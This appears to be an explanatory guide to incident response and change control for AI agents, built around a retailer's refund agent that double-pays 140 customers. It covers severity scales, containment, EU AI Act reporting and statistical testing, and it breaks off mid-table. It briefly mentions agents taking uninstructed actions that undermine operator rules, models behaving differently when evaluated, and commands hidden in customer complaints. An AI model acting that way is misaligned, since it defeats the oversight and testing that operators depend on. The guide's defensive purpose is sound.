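In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test very capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. They note that some of it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's explicit or implicit rules. Its examples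 include unauthorised financial transactions. It defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. These definitions fit the refund agent's failures more closely than anything in SP 800-61, although a single $162 overpayment might not count as significant.

Under the October definition, an action that an attacker planted through a hidden command counts as instructed, so the agencies would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the mug's owner had hidden a command in the complaint, the overpayment would be a cybersecurity incident, but the same overpayment without the command might be a control incident. Nobody would know which it was on a Saturday night, and a company that sends attacks to one team and malfunctions to another could lose hours while the two teams argue. It is safer to decide who responds first based on the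 incident's effect, and to settle the cause later.

Older evidence also suggests that a team should not wait for signs of an attacker. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and the law firm BNH.AI examined 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them, about 160 cases, involved no attacker. The figure is a poor guide to today's proportions because the cases come from before companies gave language models tools, reporters can't cover attacks that stay hidden, and attackers have more reason to target an agent that can send money. But it does show that a procedure built only around attackers would have missed most of these incidents.

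In-Q-Tel's own definition is broad enough for the retailer. Brennen defines an AI incident as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system directly or indirectly causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. The 2024 guidebook also recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before launch. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so the plan states what to do with the system in the meantime.

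Official guidance is still incomplete. In November NIST published a report on the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. An accompanying bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists as future work an update of SP 800-61 and clearer responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and use these systems. For now, companies that deploy agents have to write their own definitions, which they can do mostly by extending what they already have. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

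### Two severity scales from one company

Microsoft has published two severity scales for agent incidents, and they rank some incidents very differently. *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, uses levels P0 to P3. *Establish incident response and post-mortem processes*, a training module, uses levels P1 to P4 and illustrates them with Adventure Works, a fictional company whose agents serve customers.

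| Rank | Governance toolkit | Training module |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | **P0:** the agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now. Respond within 1 hour. Tell the incident commander and the lawyers within 1 hour. | **P1:** customers can't check out or log in, or data has gone missing. Respond within 5 minutes. Page every on-call engineer and update executives every 30 minutes. |
| Second | **P1:** the agent got past a policy and could do harm. Respond within 4 hours. Tell internal stakeholders within 24 hours. | **P2:** completed checkouts are down 10–50%, or agents are wrong more than 10% of the time. Respond within 30 minutes. Message the on-call engineer and update stakeholders every 2 hours. |
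| Third | **P2:** the agent behaves oddly, with no confirmed harm. Respond within 24 hours. Open a tracking issue. | **P3:** one agent is much slower or its quality has dropped. Fix by the next business day. Send a ticket to the relevant team. |
| Lowest | **P3:** a setting is wrong, with no effect on users. Respond within a week. Open a tracking issue. | **P4:** there are warning signs, with no effect on customers yet. Investigate in office hours. Add the work to the backlog. |

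A "P1" allows four hours under the toolkit and five minutes under the module, so a company that borrows from both needs to rename one set of labels to avoid confusing them.

The bigger difference is that the toolkit ranks an incident mainly by what the agent did, while the module ranks it mainly by how well the shop is working. The overpaid refund for the mug could qualify as P0 under the toolkit, which lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples of critical harm, but paging lawyers over $162 would be clearly excessive. Under the module, the same refund would barely count as an incident, because checkout works and one bad refund doesn't bring the agent's error rate close to 10%.

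Each scale includes guidance on whom to call that the other lacks. The toolkit includes lawyers in the response and has responders stop the agent, keep its logs, and classify the incident and appoint a commander within 15 minutes. It doesn't describe who should be on call, but the module does, with a first tier made up of an engineer who understands the model, an engineer who understands the servers, and a product manager who judges the effect on customers. Senior engineers and the engineering manager join when the first tier escalates, or when a P1 lasts more than an hour. After two hours, the incident goes to the engineering director and the product lead.

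The incident commander in the module coordinates the response and does no debugging. During a P1, the commander can approve a rollback immediately and spend up to $10,000 without asking an executive. Settling these powers in advance is useful, but the module gives lawyers no role.

Microsoft offers no evidence that either scale leads to better responses. The module's numbers are for an invented company, and any other company would need to change them. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA also tell companies to set severity scores for control incidents, but they leave a common method to future work.

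### Adjusting the rank

A team can deal with these gaps by keeping its existing scale and asking three questions before choosing a level.

Triage should take into account whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose an agent pays 140 customers twice in one incident and emails 140 customers' addresses to a stranger in another. Both incidents affect the same number of people, but the second should rank higher because nobody can undo the disclosure. After the double payment, the company can recover some of the money and write off the rest.

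One triage question is how far the error has spread. A wrong refund that finance hasn't booked is a problem for two teams. Once finance has closed the month's accounts, or another agent has used the ledger to decide how much stock to buy, people who have never heard of the refund agent will be working from bad figures. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker could have reached from the compromised session, including which other systems relied on the agent's output. The same question is equally useful for incidents that involve no attacker.

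The most urgent question is whether the agent is still acting. The toolkit's P0 covers both harm that has ended and harm that continues, but only continuing harm grows while people discuss its severity. The harm in the mug case ended as soon as the money left, so a manager could deal with it on Monday if she were sure it was a single case. She usually can't be sure, which is a reason to treat an unexplained wrong payment as continuing harm until somebody has checked the other payments.

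Meghnagi and colleagues describe an existing security method from OWASP that scores an incident from 1 to 4 on five kinds of impact, including lost data, financial and reputational damage, and the effort of repair. The highest score becomes the incident's rank, so one severe impact is enough to rank the whole incident as severe. The effort of repair is a rough proxy for reversibility, but none of the five scores measures whether the agent is still running.

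Microsoft's security staff say that a model that gives wrong medical information is a more serious problem than one that gets a trivia question wrong, even if the error rates are identical. They conclude that a severity scale can guide judgement but can't replace it, which applies to any of these methods.

### Paying 140 customers twice

At 4 p.m. on a Friday, the retailer's payments team releases a new version of its refund tool. The old version sent the money and then returned "confirmed". The new one holds refunds to one bank's cards for an hour and returns "pending" in the meantime. The support team's instructions tell the agent to try once more if a refund isn't confirmed. The agent sees "pending", tries again, gets "pending" again and tells the customer that the money is on its way. An hour later the tool sends both payments. Each call is within the $200 limit, and neither returns an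 error. For the support team this is a silent change. Change control covers whether the payments team should have announced it.

**Detection.** At 10 a.m. on Saturday, the engineer on call receives Finance's daily list, which shows 118 orders whose refunds exceed the price. The agent has handled about 2,000 refunds since the release. Some companies now let AI agents make this first assessment, but here the engineer decides whether to act. The 118 orders are enough because the engineer needs only reasonable suspicion.

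At 10:05, before she knows the cause, the engineer decides alone to stop the agent. Microsoft's security staff recommend containing the harm first and investigating alongside. She still has to choose how much to stop. Saul warned that containment gets harder when responders have to decide whether to stop an agent partway through a task while other systems depend on it. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. The engineer therefore withdraws only the agent's permission to use the refund tool, so the agent can still answer questions about deliveries.

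This narrower stop leaves two problems. First, the agent can no longer pay refunds but may go on promising them, and the Air Canada decision suggests that the retailer would have to honour those promises. So she also sends every refund request to the clerks' queue. Second, payments already waiting in the payments tool will go out within the hour whether or not the agent is running. She phones the payments team's on-call engineer, who has the authority to hold those payments and does so. If nobody had answered within ten minutes, she would have followed a rule set beforehand and phoned the payments manager at home.

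**Preserving the logs.** She copies the evidence before anyone edits the agent's instructions or restarts anything. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping, at a minimum, the requests to the model, its outputs, its tool calls, its searches of company records, and the identity of the user or system behind each one. She also copies the current instructions, the agent's memory, and the version names of the model and the refund tool. Replaying a complaint through an agent provides only weak evidence, so investigators have to reconstruct what happened from the logs.

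She doesn't need permission to save these records, but the complaints contain personal data, so the company's privacy officer decides who may read them. Somebody should also check the expiry dates, because the toolkit keeps some technical traces for only 90 days by default, and a dispute with a bank could last longer.

**Ranking.** The engineer sets the first rank, and the incident commander can change it. Under the toolkit, this incident is a P0 because the agent has caused financial harm. If the engineer applies the module's thresholds literally, it is only a P3, because checkout works and about 140 wrong refunds out of 2,000 is a 7% error rate, below the 10% needed for a P2. The relevant team fixes a P3 on the next business day, which here is Monday. At roughly eight double payments an hour, an agent left running until then would have paid about 370 more customers twice.

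Under the module, staff should also ask whether the problem is growing and choose the higher level when in doubt. The agent was still making payments when she found the problem, finance had already booked the refunds, and the company can recover only part of the money. The answers to all three questions support the highest level, so she chooses it. The commander can lower it once the payments are on hold and the list of customers is complete.

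The support manager has overall responsibility for wrong refunds, so she takes command at 10:20. Her team's change record lists no changes since Tuesday. To find the owner, the engineer compares the tool's responses before and after the first double payment. He or she finds that "pending" appeared on Friday at 4 p.m., which matches a release in the payments team's record.

The payments team can argue that no sensible program pays again when it sees "pending", and the support team can reply that the tool contract promised a confirmation. Both are right, but neither point matters yet. The support manager keeps the incident until the payments manager explicitly accepts the repair of the tool, and the support manager stays in charge of the outcome even after that. Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four natural owners of an AI incident (the security team, the AI platform team, the application's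 owner, and the privacy or legal office) and warn that without clear roles nobody responds.

The payments manager decides to restore the old version of the tool, and his team does so by noon.

The rollback stops new double payments but doesn't recover the money already paid out. The finance manager takes charge of reconciling the records. Her staff search the saved tool calls for repeated refunds and find 22 more customers. The first list missed them because each was due a small partial refund, and even twice that amount was less than the purchase price. The total is now 140 customers and $8,400, an average of $60 each.

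She corrects the ledger on her own authority. The head of customer operations, who set the tolerable losses, decides whether to ask for the money back. The goodwill and clerks' time lost in reclaiming $60 from an annoyed customer may be worth more than the money recovered, so he might well write off the smaller sums. If the company does reclaim money, a person should check the list first, since a mistake in the correction would take money from customers who owe nothing.

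The support manager approves a message to the 140 customers, and it goes out before the company takes any money back. She also tells finance, payments and the head of customer operations what is known and what isn't. The company's lawyer decides whether the bank, a regulator or anyone else outside the company has to be told about the incident.

Only the support manager can restore the agent's access to refunds. She waits until the payments team has restored the tool and her engineer has tested the agent against both answers, "confirmed" and "pending". Because one clean test proves little about an agent, Microsoft's security staff recommend monitoring the system under varied conditions for a while after a fix, so she has the finance team run its list every hour over the weekend.

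The training module calls for a post-incident review with everyone who responded, within 48 hours of the end of the incident. The support manager leads it, and someone from outside both teams should attend. Each improvement needs a named person and a date. In the module's invented example of a review, the incident commander hadn't known who had the authority to roll back a model, a gap that a real team is better off discovering in a rehearsal. One finding in The Future Society's (2026) report on a 2025 roundtable about serious AI incidents is that response capacity exists only on paper.

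### When the law may require a report

The lawyer's decision is easy in this case, at least under the EU AI Act. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, so a company that builds an agent on a rented model may be one. But a refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, and double refunds are not a serious incident. The Act limits that term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

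If the same team later builds an agent that screens job applicants, the duty could matter a great deal, because a biased agent may breach those laws without raising an error. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the company using the system becomes aware of the incident:

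- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement of EU law, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

The starting date is less clear than the deadlines. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendment postponing the high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and warns companies not to assume that every deadline moved. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date apparently stayed the same. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty is formally in force but has little to apply to until the first high-risk rules begin in December 2027. A company that builds such systems should get a lawyer's opinion.

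Guidance written for engineers can be out of date on such points. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, calls the reporting duty Article 62, its number in an early draft of the Act. The recipient of a report can also vary. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment puts the EU's AI Office in charge of systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and the Office will receive some of the serious-incident reports. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template that shows which facts a team will have to collect.

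Other laws are more likely to affect the retailer. If the agent emailed customers' addresses to a stranger, EU data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to notify the regulator. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend working out before an incident which notification laws apply to each AI system. Even for lawyers, it isn't always clear whether the AI Act requires a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that one incident involving an AI developer's own agents was reportable but that future ones may not be.

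Incident reporting should not slow down the engineer on call. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats reporting and response as separate tasks in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Response happens in real time, and a report follows within a set period. The Forum also warns that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond.

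In practice, the engineer stops the agent, saves the logs and then asks whether the incident could have injured someone, treated people unfairly, exposed personal data or disrupted an essential service. If the answer is yes or "not sure", she calls the lawyer on duty and goes back to work. The lawyer writes down when the company became aware of the incident, decides whether the law requires a report and, if so, sends it. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the lawyer doesn't need to wait until the cause is known. A two-day limit means the legal team needs someone on call at weekends.

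The duty to preserve evidence can conflict with the desire to fix the system. Until a provider has told the authorities about a serious incident, it may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Withdrawing the agent's access to a tool should be safe, since it leaves the agent's instructions and model unchanged, but rewriting the instructions to see whether the fault disappears would be risky. The toolkit's workflow could lead a team to make such a change too early, because it puts notifying regulators after fixing the system, although it separately tells responders to inform the lawyers within an hour of a P0. For a possible serious incident, the lawyers must notify the authority before the team makes its first experimental change.

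## What counts as a change and how it is controlled

Friday's release of the refund tool was in the payments team's change record but not in the support team's. Such records usually cover only the code that a team releases itself. ITIL, a widely used handbook of IT service management, defines a change more broadly, as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly. By that definition, the tool's new "pending" reply was a change to the refund agent, although nobody had modified the agent itself.

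### What can alter an agent

| What can change | Who can change it | Does the support team find out? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The AI company, or the lead engineer by choosing another version | Usually, if a dated version is closing; not always, if the team uses a general name | Only while the supplier still offers the old version |
| Instructions | Anyone on the support team with editing rights | Yes, if every edit goes into the change record | Yes, within minutes |
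| Tools and their contracts | The payments team, or an outside supplier | Only if the tool's owner tells them | The owner can restore the tool, but not the money it sent |
| Permissions and limits | The support manager, the security team, or an account administrator | Often not, if an administrator widens a role that several systems share | Yes, except for what the agent did or disclosed in the meantime |
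| Memory | The agent as it works, and indirectly customers through what they write | Rarely, because nobody makes an edit | Yes, if the team keeps dated copies |
| Data the agent reads | Whoever maintains prices, orders and the returns policy | Rarely | Staff can correct the data, but not the refunds already based on it |
| Checks around the agent | The support manager, the head of customer operations, or the AI company through its own filters | Yes for the retailer's checks, rarely for the supplier's | Yes for the retailer's checks |

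Rewording the description of a payments tool would hardly count as a change in ordinary software, because the programs that call the tool carry on as before. But an agent reads the description to decide which tool to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that misleading descriptions can make an agent choose tools unreliably, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A technical writer in payments can therefore change what the support team's agent does by making a harmless-looking edit to a tool's description.

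Permissions tend to grow without anyone deciding to expand them. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then approve payments. The agencies recommend logging every change of privileges, auditing the log regularly, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

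The change in the last row of the table is easy to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. Suppose the head of customer operations moves two clerks from reviewing refunds to another job. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them reach customers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes a list of changes that may affect the risk of an AI system. The list includes changes to human oversight like this one, along with changes to filters and other safeguards.

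A change made by one team can also affect another team's system. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how easily its ward alarm should go off. The first supplier recalibrates its scores on newer patients, which makes them more accurate. The alarm may now work worse because its makers tested it with the old scores. The hospital has no change on record for the alarm, even though neither supplier was careless.

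### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes by the kind of approval they need. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood type of change approved in advance, so staff can make it as long as they follow the procedure. Each normal change needs its own risk assessment and authorisation. A manager may do this for a small change, while a large one may go to a change advisory board, which has members from the affected teams. An emergency change can't wait for the usual assessment, so one person or a small group authorises it quickly and the full review comes afterwards.

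The refund agent's changes might divide as follows:

- **Standard:** lowering the refund limit, restoring the last tested instructions, correcting the shop's opening hours in the agent's replies.
- **Normal:** moving to a new model version, rewording anything about refunds, adding a tool, raising the limit, letting the agent remember more, reducing clerks' review, or altering what the refund tool returns.
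- **Emergency:** withdrawing the agent's access on Saturday, rolling back the refund tool, or blocking a trick that customers are sharing online.

Most changes that reduce the agent's power can be standard changes, and those that increase it should be normal changes. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. Replacing "may refund" with "should refund" changes one word but could cost more than adding a page about delivery times. Even restoring earlier instructions is low-risk only if they still suit the current tools. Last month's instructions, for example, may not tell the agent what to do when a tool returns "pending".

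The payments team should have treated Friday's release as a normal change and told the support manager beforehand, because the tool's new reply broke the tool contract. They probably saw the release as routine, since the tool still sent refunds and no customer had to do anything differently. To reliably warn the teams a change affects, they need a list of every agent that calls the tool.

Silent changes don't fit any of the three classes, because nobody on the team asked for them. When the team discovers one, the lead engineer can still decide whether to accept the new behaviour, adapt the instructions or switch the agent off, and then record the decision. The team can handle an announced shutdown of a model version as a normal change.

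### From pinned versions to full release

Suppose the AI company is retiring the model version that the refund agent uses, and the lead engineer has three months to move the agent to a newer one.

She starts by pinning everything she can, which means fixing it at a known version until someone decides to change it. She keeps one record of the dated model version, the instructions, the tool versions, the permissions and the settings, along with a copy of the agent's memory. The record covers the whole combination because a rollback that restores only one part can create a mixture that nobody has tested. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting an agent to approved tools and tool versions, and keeping a way to return to behaviour that the team knows is good. She can't pin customers' behaviour, the live order data or the supplier's computers.

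Next she runs a fixed test set, which might contain 300 past complaints, including the one about the mug, some repeat claims and some attempts to trick the agent. A clerk has worked out the right refund for each complaint, and a simple program compares it with the amount the agent paid. The tests have to use the real refund tool, in a copy of the system that moves no money. Many teams test against a stand-in that always returns "confirmed". With that stand-in, the agent would have passed every test on Friday evening while paying real customers twice.

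An update that passes its tests may still be faulty. The security agencies warn that language models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and AI developers have withdrawn updates that had passed testing. The engineer therefore runs the new version on live complaints for a few days, letting it decide on refunds but not pay them, and compares its decisions with the old version's. This doesn't affect customers, but it can't reveal faults that appear only after a payment.

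She then releases the new version to 5% of customers (a canary release). She assigns each customer to one version, so that nobody who writes twice gets answers from both. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, which she could do by starting the new version with a $50 limit.

Before the release, the support manager writes down what would make her withdraw it and how long the trial will last. The trial has to run long enough for the slowest harm to appear. The refund tool held its payments for an hour, so a half-hour trial of Friday's release would have ended successfully before the first double payment. Finance's list takes up to a day, and disputes with banks can take weeks. She also compares the new version with the old one over the same days, because Saturday's complaints may differ from Tuesday's.

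If the results are acceptable, the release goes to 25% of customers and then to everyone, with a pause at each stage. Otherwise the engineer returns the 5% to the old version, and finance corrects any wrong refunds. A small release limits the blast radius, which is the number of systems, records or people one faulty action can affect.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the new version handles all 300 complaints correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails on a share *p* of refunds, and runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

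(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. So 300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than one time in twenty. The agent handled about 2,000 refunds in the 18 hours after Friday's release, or roughly 2,700 a day, so even a 1% failure rate would mean about 27 wrong refunds a day. It takes 3,000 clean runs to support a rate below about 0.1%.

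Most agents fail sometimes, so the manager more often has to compare two failure rates. Say the old version fails on 2% of refunds and she wants to know if the new one fails on 4%. She has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. A 5% two-sided test gives a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty when nothing has changed. Power of 80% means that the test detects a real rise of the stated size four times out of five. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

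*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With rates of 2% and 4%, the answer is about 1,140 runs of each version. The number depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Failure rate rises from 2% to | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 3,800 |
| 4% | about 1,140 |
| 6% | about 370 |
| 10% | about 130 |

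A test of 100 runs, which many teams would find thorough, can hardly distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. An agent that fails 2% of the time will fail four or more runs in about 14% of such tests, and one that fails 4% of the time will fail two or fewer in about 23%. A manager who reads "no significant difference" after 100 runs has therefore learned little about whether the agent got worse.

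Some tests legitimately need fewer runs. If months of records establish the old rate, roughly 500 runs of the new version are enough. With 5% of the refund agent's traffic, the new version gets about 135 runs a day, so the test takes around four days. A manager who only wants to detect a worsening can use a one-sided test, which takes about 900 runs of each version.

These figures assume that runs are independent, but test runs often aren't. An agent that gets a complaint right once will probably get it right again, so 300 runs made by running 30 complaints ten times each may give little more information than 30 runs would. In the worst case, the upper bound is 3/30, or 10%. Testing new complaints adds more information than repeating old ones.

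The test set also has to resemble the real work. Past complaints contain nothing about products that go on sale next week, and customers trying to cheat will look for cases the team didn't think of. If engineers reword the instructions until every test passes, the results are weak evidence of how the agent will handle other complaints. They should set some complaints aside for the final check only.

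The check can miss failures. If it catches only half of them, a measured failure rate below 1% means the true rate is below 2%. A failure rate also treats all failures alike. Two versions that each fail 2% of the time could do very different amounts of harm if one overpays by $5 and the other emails out customers' addresses. The manager should count severe failures separately and accept that testing will rarely show they are rare enough.

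Checking canary results repeatedly as they come in also makes false alarms more likely. If someone checks five times and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early for obvious harm is fine. For subtler differences, they should fix the number of runs beforehand or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

### Finding changes that nobody announced

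The same test set can reveal silent changes. The team pins everything under its control and reruns the tests every night. If the results shift when the team has changed nothing, something outside its control has probably changed. Repeating the same complaints is reasonable here because the team is only checking whether the agent still treats them as it used to.

Results flip even when nobody has changed anything, as 15 out of 100 did in the REFLEX runs, so an engineer who gets an alert for every flip will soon ignore the alerts. She has to compare failure rates instead, though a nightly test at the 5% level still gives about 1.5 false alarms a month. A sensible response to an alarm is to rerun a larger set immediately and call people only if the shift persists.

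A nightly test on 100 complaints will catch a jump in wrong refunds from 2% to 20% on the first night. Detecting a rise to 4% takes 1,200 runs, or 12 nights, and in that time the agent would make about 650 more wrong refunds than usual. Finance's daily list may catch such small changes faster, since it covers every real refund.

To find the source of a change, the team can run one set of questions through the model alone and another through the whole agent. If only the agent's answers change, the cause is more likely to be a tool, the memory or the data. If the supplier reveals next-word probabilities, the team can detect a changed model cheaply with hourly checks like those researchers ran on 189 rented endpoints, though these checks don't show whether the agent has become worse at handling refunds.

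The grading method has to stay fixed too. If a second language model grades the agent's answers, the supplier can change that model, and the grades will shift even though the agent hasn't changed. An arithmetic check on the refund avoids this. Schnurr also mentions that AI companies sometimes test updated versions on a random selection of users. A nightly test may therefore get the old model while some customers get the new one.

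### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

EU law will treat some changes to a high-risk AI system as creating a new system. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers changes made after the system went on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Such a change is substantial if it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

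The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that existing EU guidance on products lets companies skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. If someone other than the original provider makes the change, they become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer would make a substantial modification by extending the system to all its job adverts, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off through the supplier's settings page. It is also unclear whether the supplier would make one by replacing the underlying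 model with a newer one.

That last case will come up often for agents, because model versions are retired every few months. The word "foreseen" lets providers prepare by describing expected changes in the first assessment, such as moving to newer models, and setting limits on how far performance may shift. A broader assessment takes more work at the start but may avoid several later ones. It is uncertain how broad it can be. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines when Schnurr's paper came out in June 2026. The paper had support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lenient guidelines.

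These rules don't apply to the refund agent, but a company can bring an AI system under them without changing any software. If human resources starts using a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, that new use can make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The change record therefore needs to cover new uses as well as new versions.

### Model-risk guidance for US banks

Banks were controlling changes to statistical models long before anyone ran AI agents. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to have qualified people check that each model works as intended, which is called validation, and to repeat it after material changes. People still cite SR 11-7 as the rule for AI in banking.

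On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance, on the grounds that they are novel and changing rapidly. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards.

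AI agents are outside the scope of the regulators' guidance on model risk, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that they remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. A critic in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that bankers would have to sort out agents for themselves. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about their AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters story reported in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

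The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use before deployment and again after a material change. Banks may also decide how often to validate a system based on how fast it changes and whether it relies on continuously updated models. They may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. These measures are optional, since the framework places no new requirements on banks.

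The OCC (2026) states that its examiners may classify risk by the consequences of failure and by how much authority a bank has given an agent, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Raising an agent's refund limit may therefore deserve more scrutiny than upgrading its model.

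SR 26-2 excludes agents, but a manager can still borrow ideas from it. It accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and restrict or monitor its use. The same rule is reasonable for an emergency change to an agent. SR 26-2 also expects banks to check models from outside suppliers and keep monitoring them, even when the suppliers won't reveal how the models work.

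### Approval boards and automated gates

A company can send normal changes to an advisory board or to automated gates, which are programs that block a release unless it passes set tests. Research on ordinary software has mostly favoured the gates. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported from surveys of software professionals that approval by a manager or board outside the team was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, from the same research programme, found that organisations with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

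Surveys like these can't show that boards cause poor performance. A company with fragile systems may set up a board because its changes keep failing. The surveys also defined a failed change as one that degraded the service and required someone to repair it. The $180 refund for the mug would not have counted, so we can learn little from the findings about the failures that matter most here.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined nearly a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The high approval rate may mean that teams prepare carefully because they know a board will question them. Smaller and more frequent releases succeeded more often, but so did changes at firms with well-established governance.

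Two failures show the limits of each approach. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no second person checked. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A second reader might have helped. In 2024, a bug in an automated validator at the security company CrowdStrike let a faulty update through. The update went to customers everywhere at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A staged release would have reduced the damage.

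The argument for automation is stronger for agents in one respect, because a board can read a reworded instruction but nobody can tell from the wording how the agent will treat 2,700 complaints a day. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored account of a 2026 roundtable of bank risk managers, concludes that another layer of approval won't control agents and that controls have to be built into the workflow. Cisco helped to organise the roundtable and sells technology of this kind, but the point is sound. The participants still considered policies and committee reviews necessary.

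A person has to decide whether an agent should have a new power at all, because tests can't settle that question. No test result shows, for example, that $500 is an acceptable refund limit. Some large technology companies also favor human approval. Amazon responded to outages by requiring senior engineers to sign off some changes. The value of human approval depends on whether reviewers catch errors, and establishing that requires experimental evidence.

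A mixture of controls is probably best for the retailer. Rewordings and model upgrades go through the tests and the canary release, and the lead engineer authorises each stage. The support manager personally approves anything that lets the agent spend more, reach more data or work with less review. Changes to a shared tool go to a short weekly meeting of support, payments and finance, and the payments team's release must also pass the support team's tests. A meeting alone might well have missed Friday's fault, since somebody would have had to remember that the agent retries when it doesn't see "confirmed". The tests would have caught it if they had used the new tool and waited an hour for the payments to go out.

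## A formal test of how well a team's arrangements cover agent failures

The retailer now has named owners, an engineer who can stop the agent at any hour, and tests for changes to the refund tool. Its managers still want to know in advance which failures these arrangements miss. Iyer's *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, published in July 2026, gives a method for working this out on paper. The method uses a description of a team's arrangements and a list of possible failures to score how well the arrangements would cope with each failure. The scores follow from the descriptions and Iyer's assumptions, and are not measurements of real teams.

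### Five parts and three scores

Iyer treats a team's arrangements as a set of five parts, written R = ⟨O, T, E, A, M⟩:

- **Ownership (O)** links each part of the system to the role that answers for it.
- **Verification (T)** is the team's tests and other checks.
- **Escalation triggers (E)** are the conditions that raise an alarm.
- **Authority (A)** is what each role may do to contain a failure, such as rolling back a release.
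- **Monitoring (M)** is the set of events the team can observe.

For each failure, the team gets three scores from 0 to 2.

| Score | Detection | Containment | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
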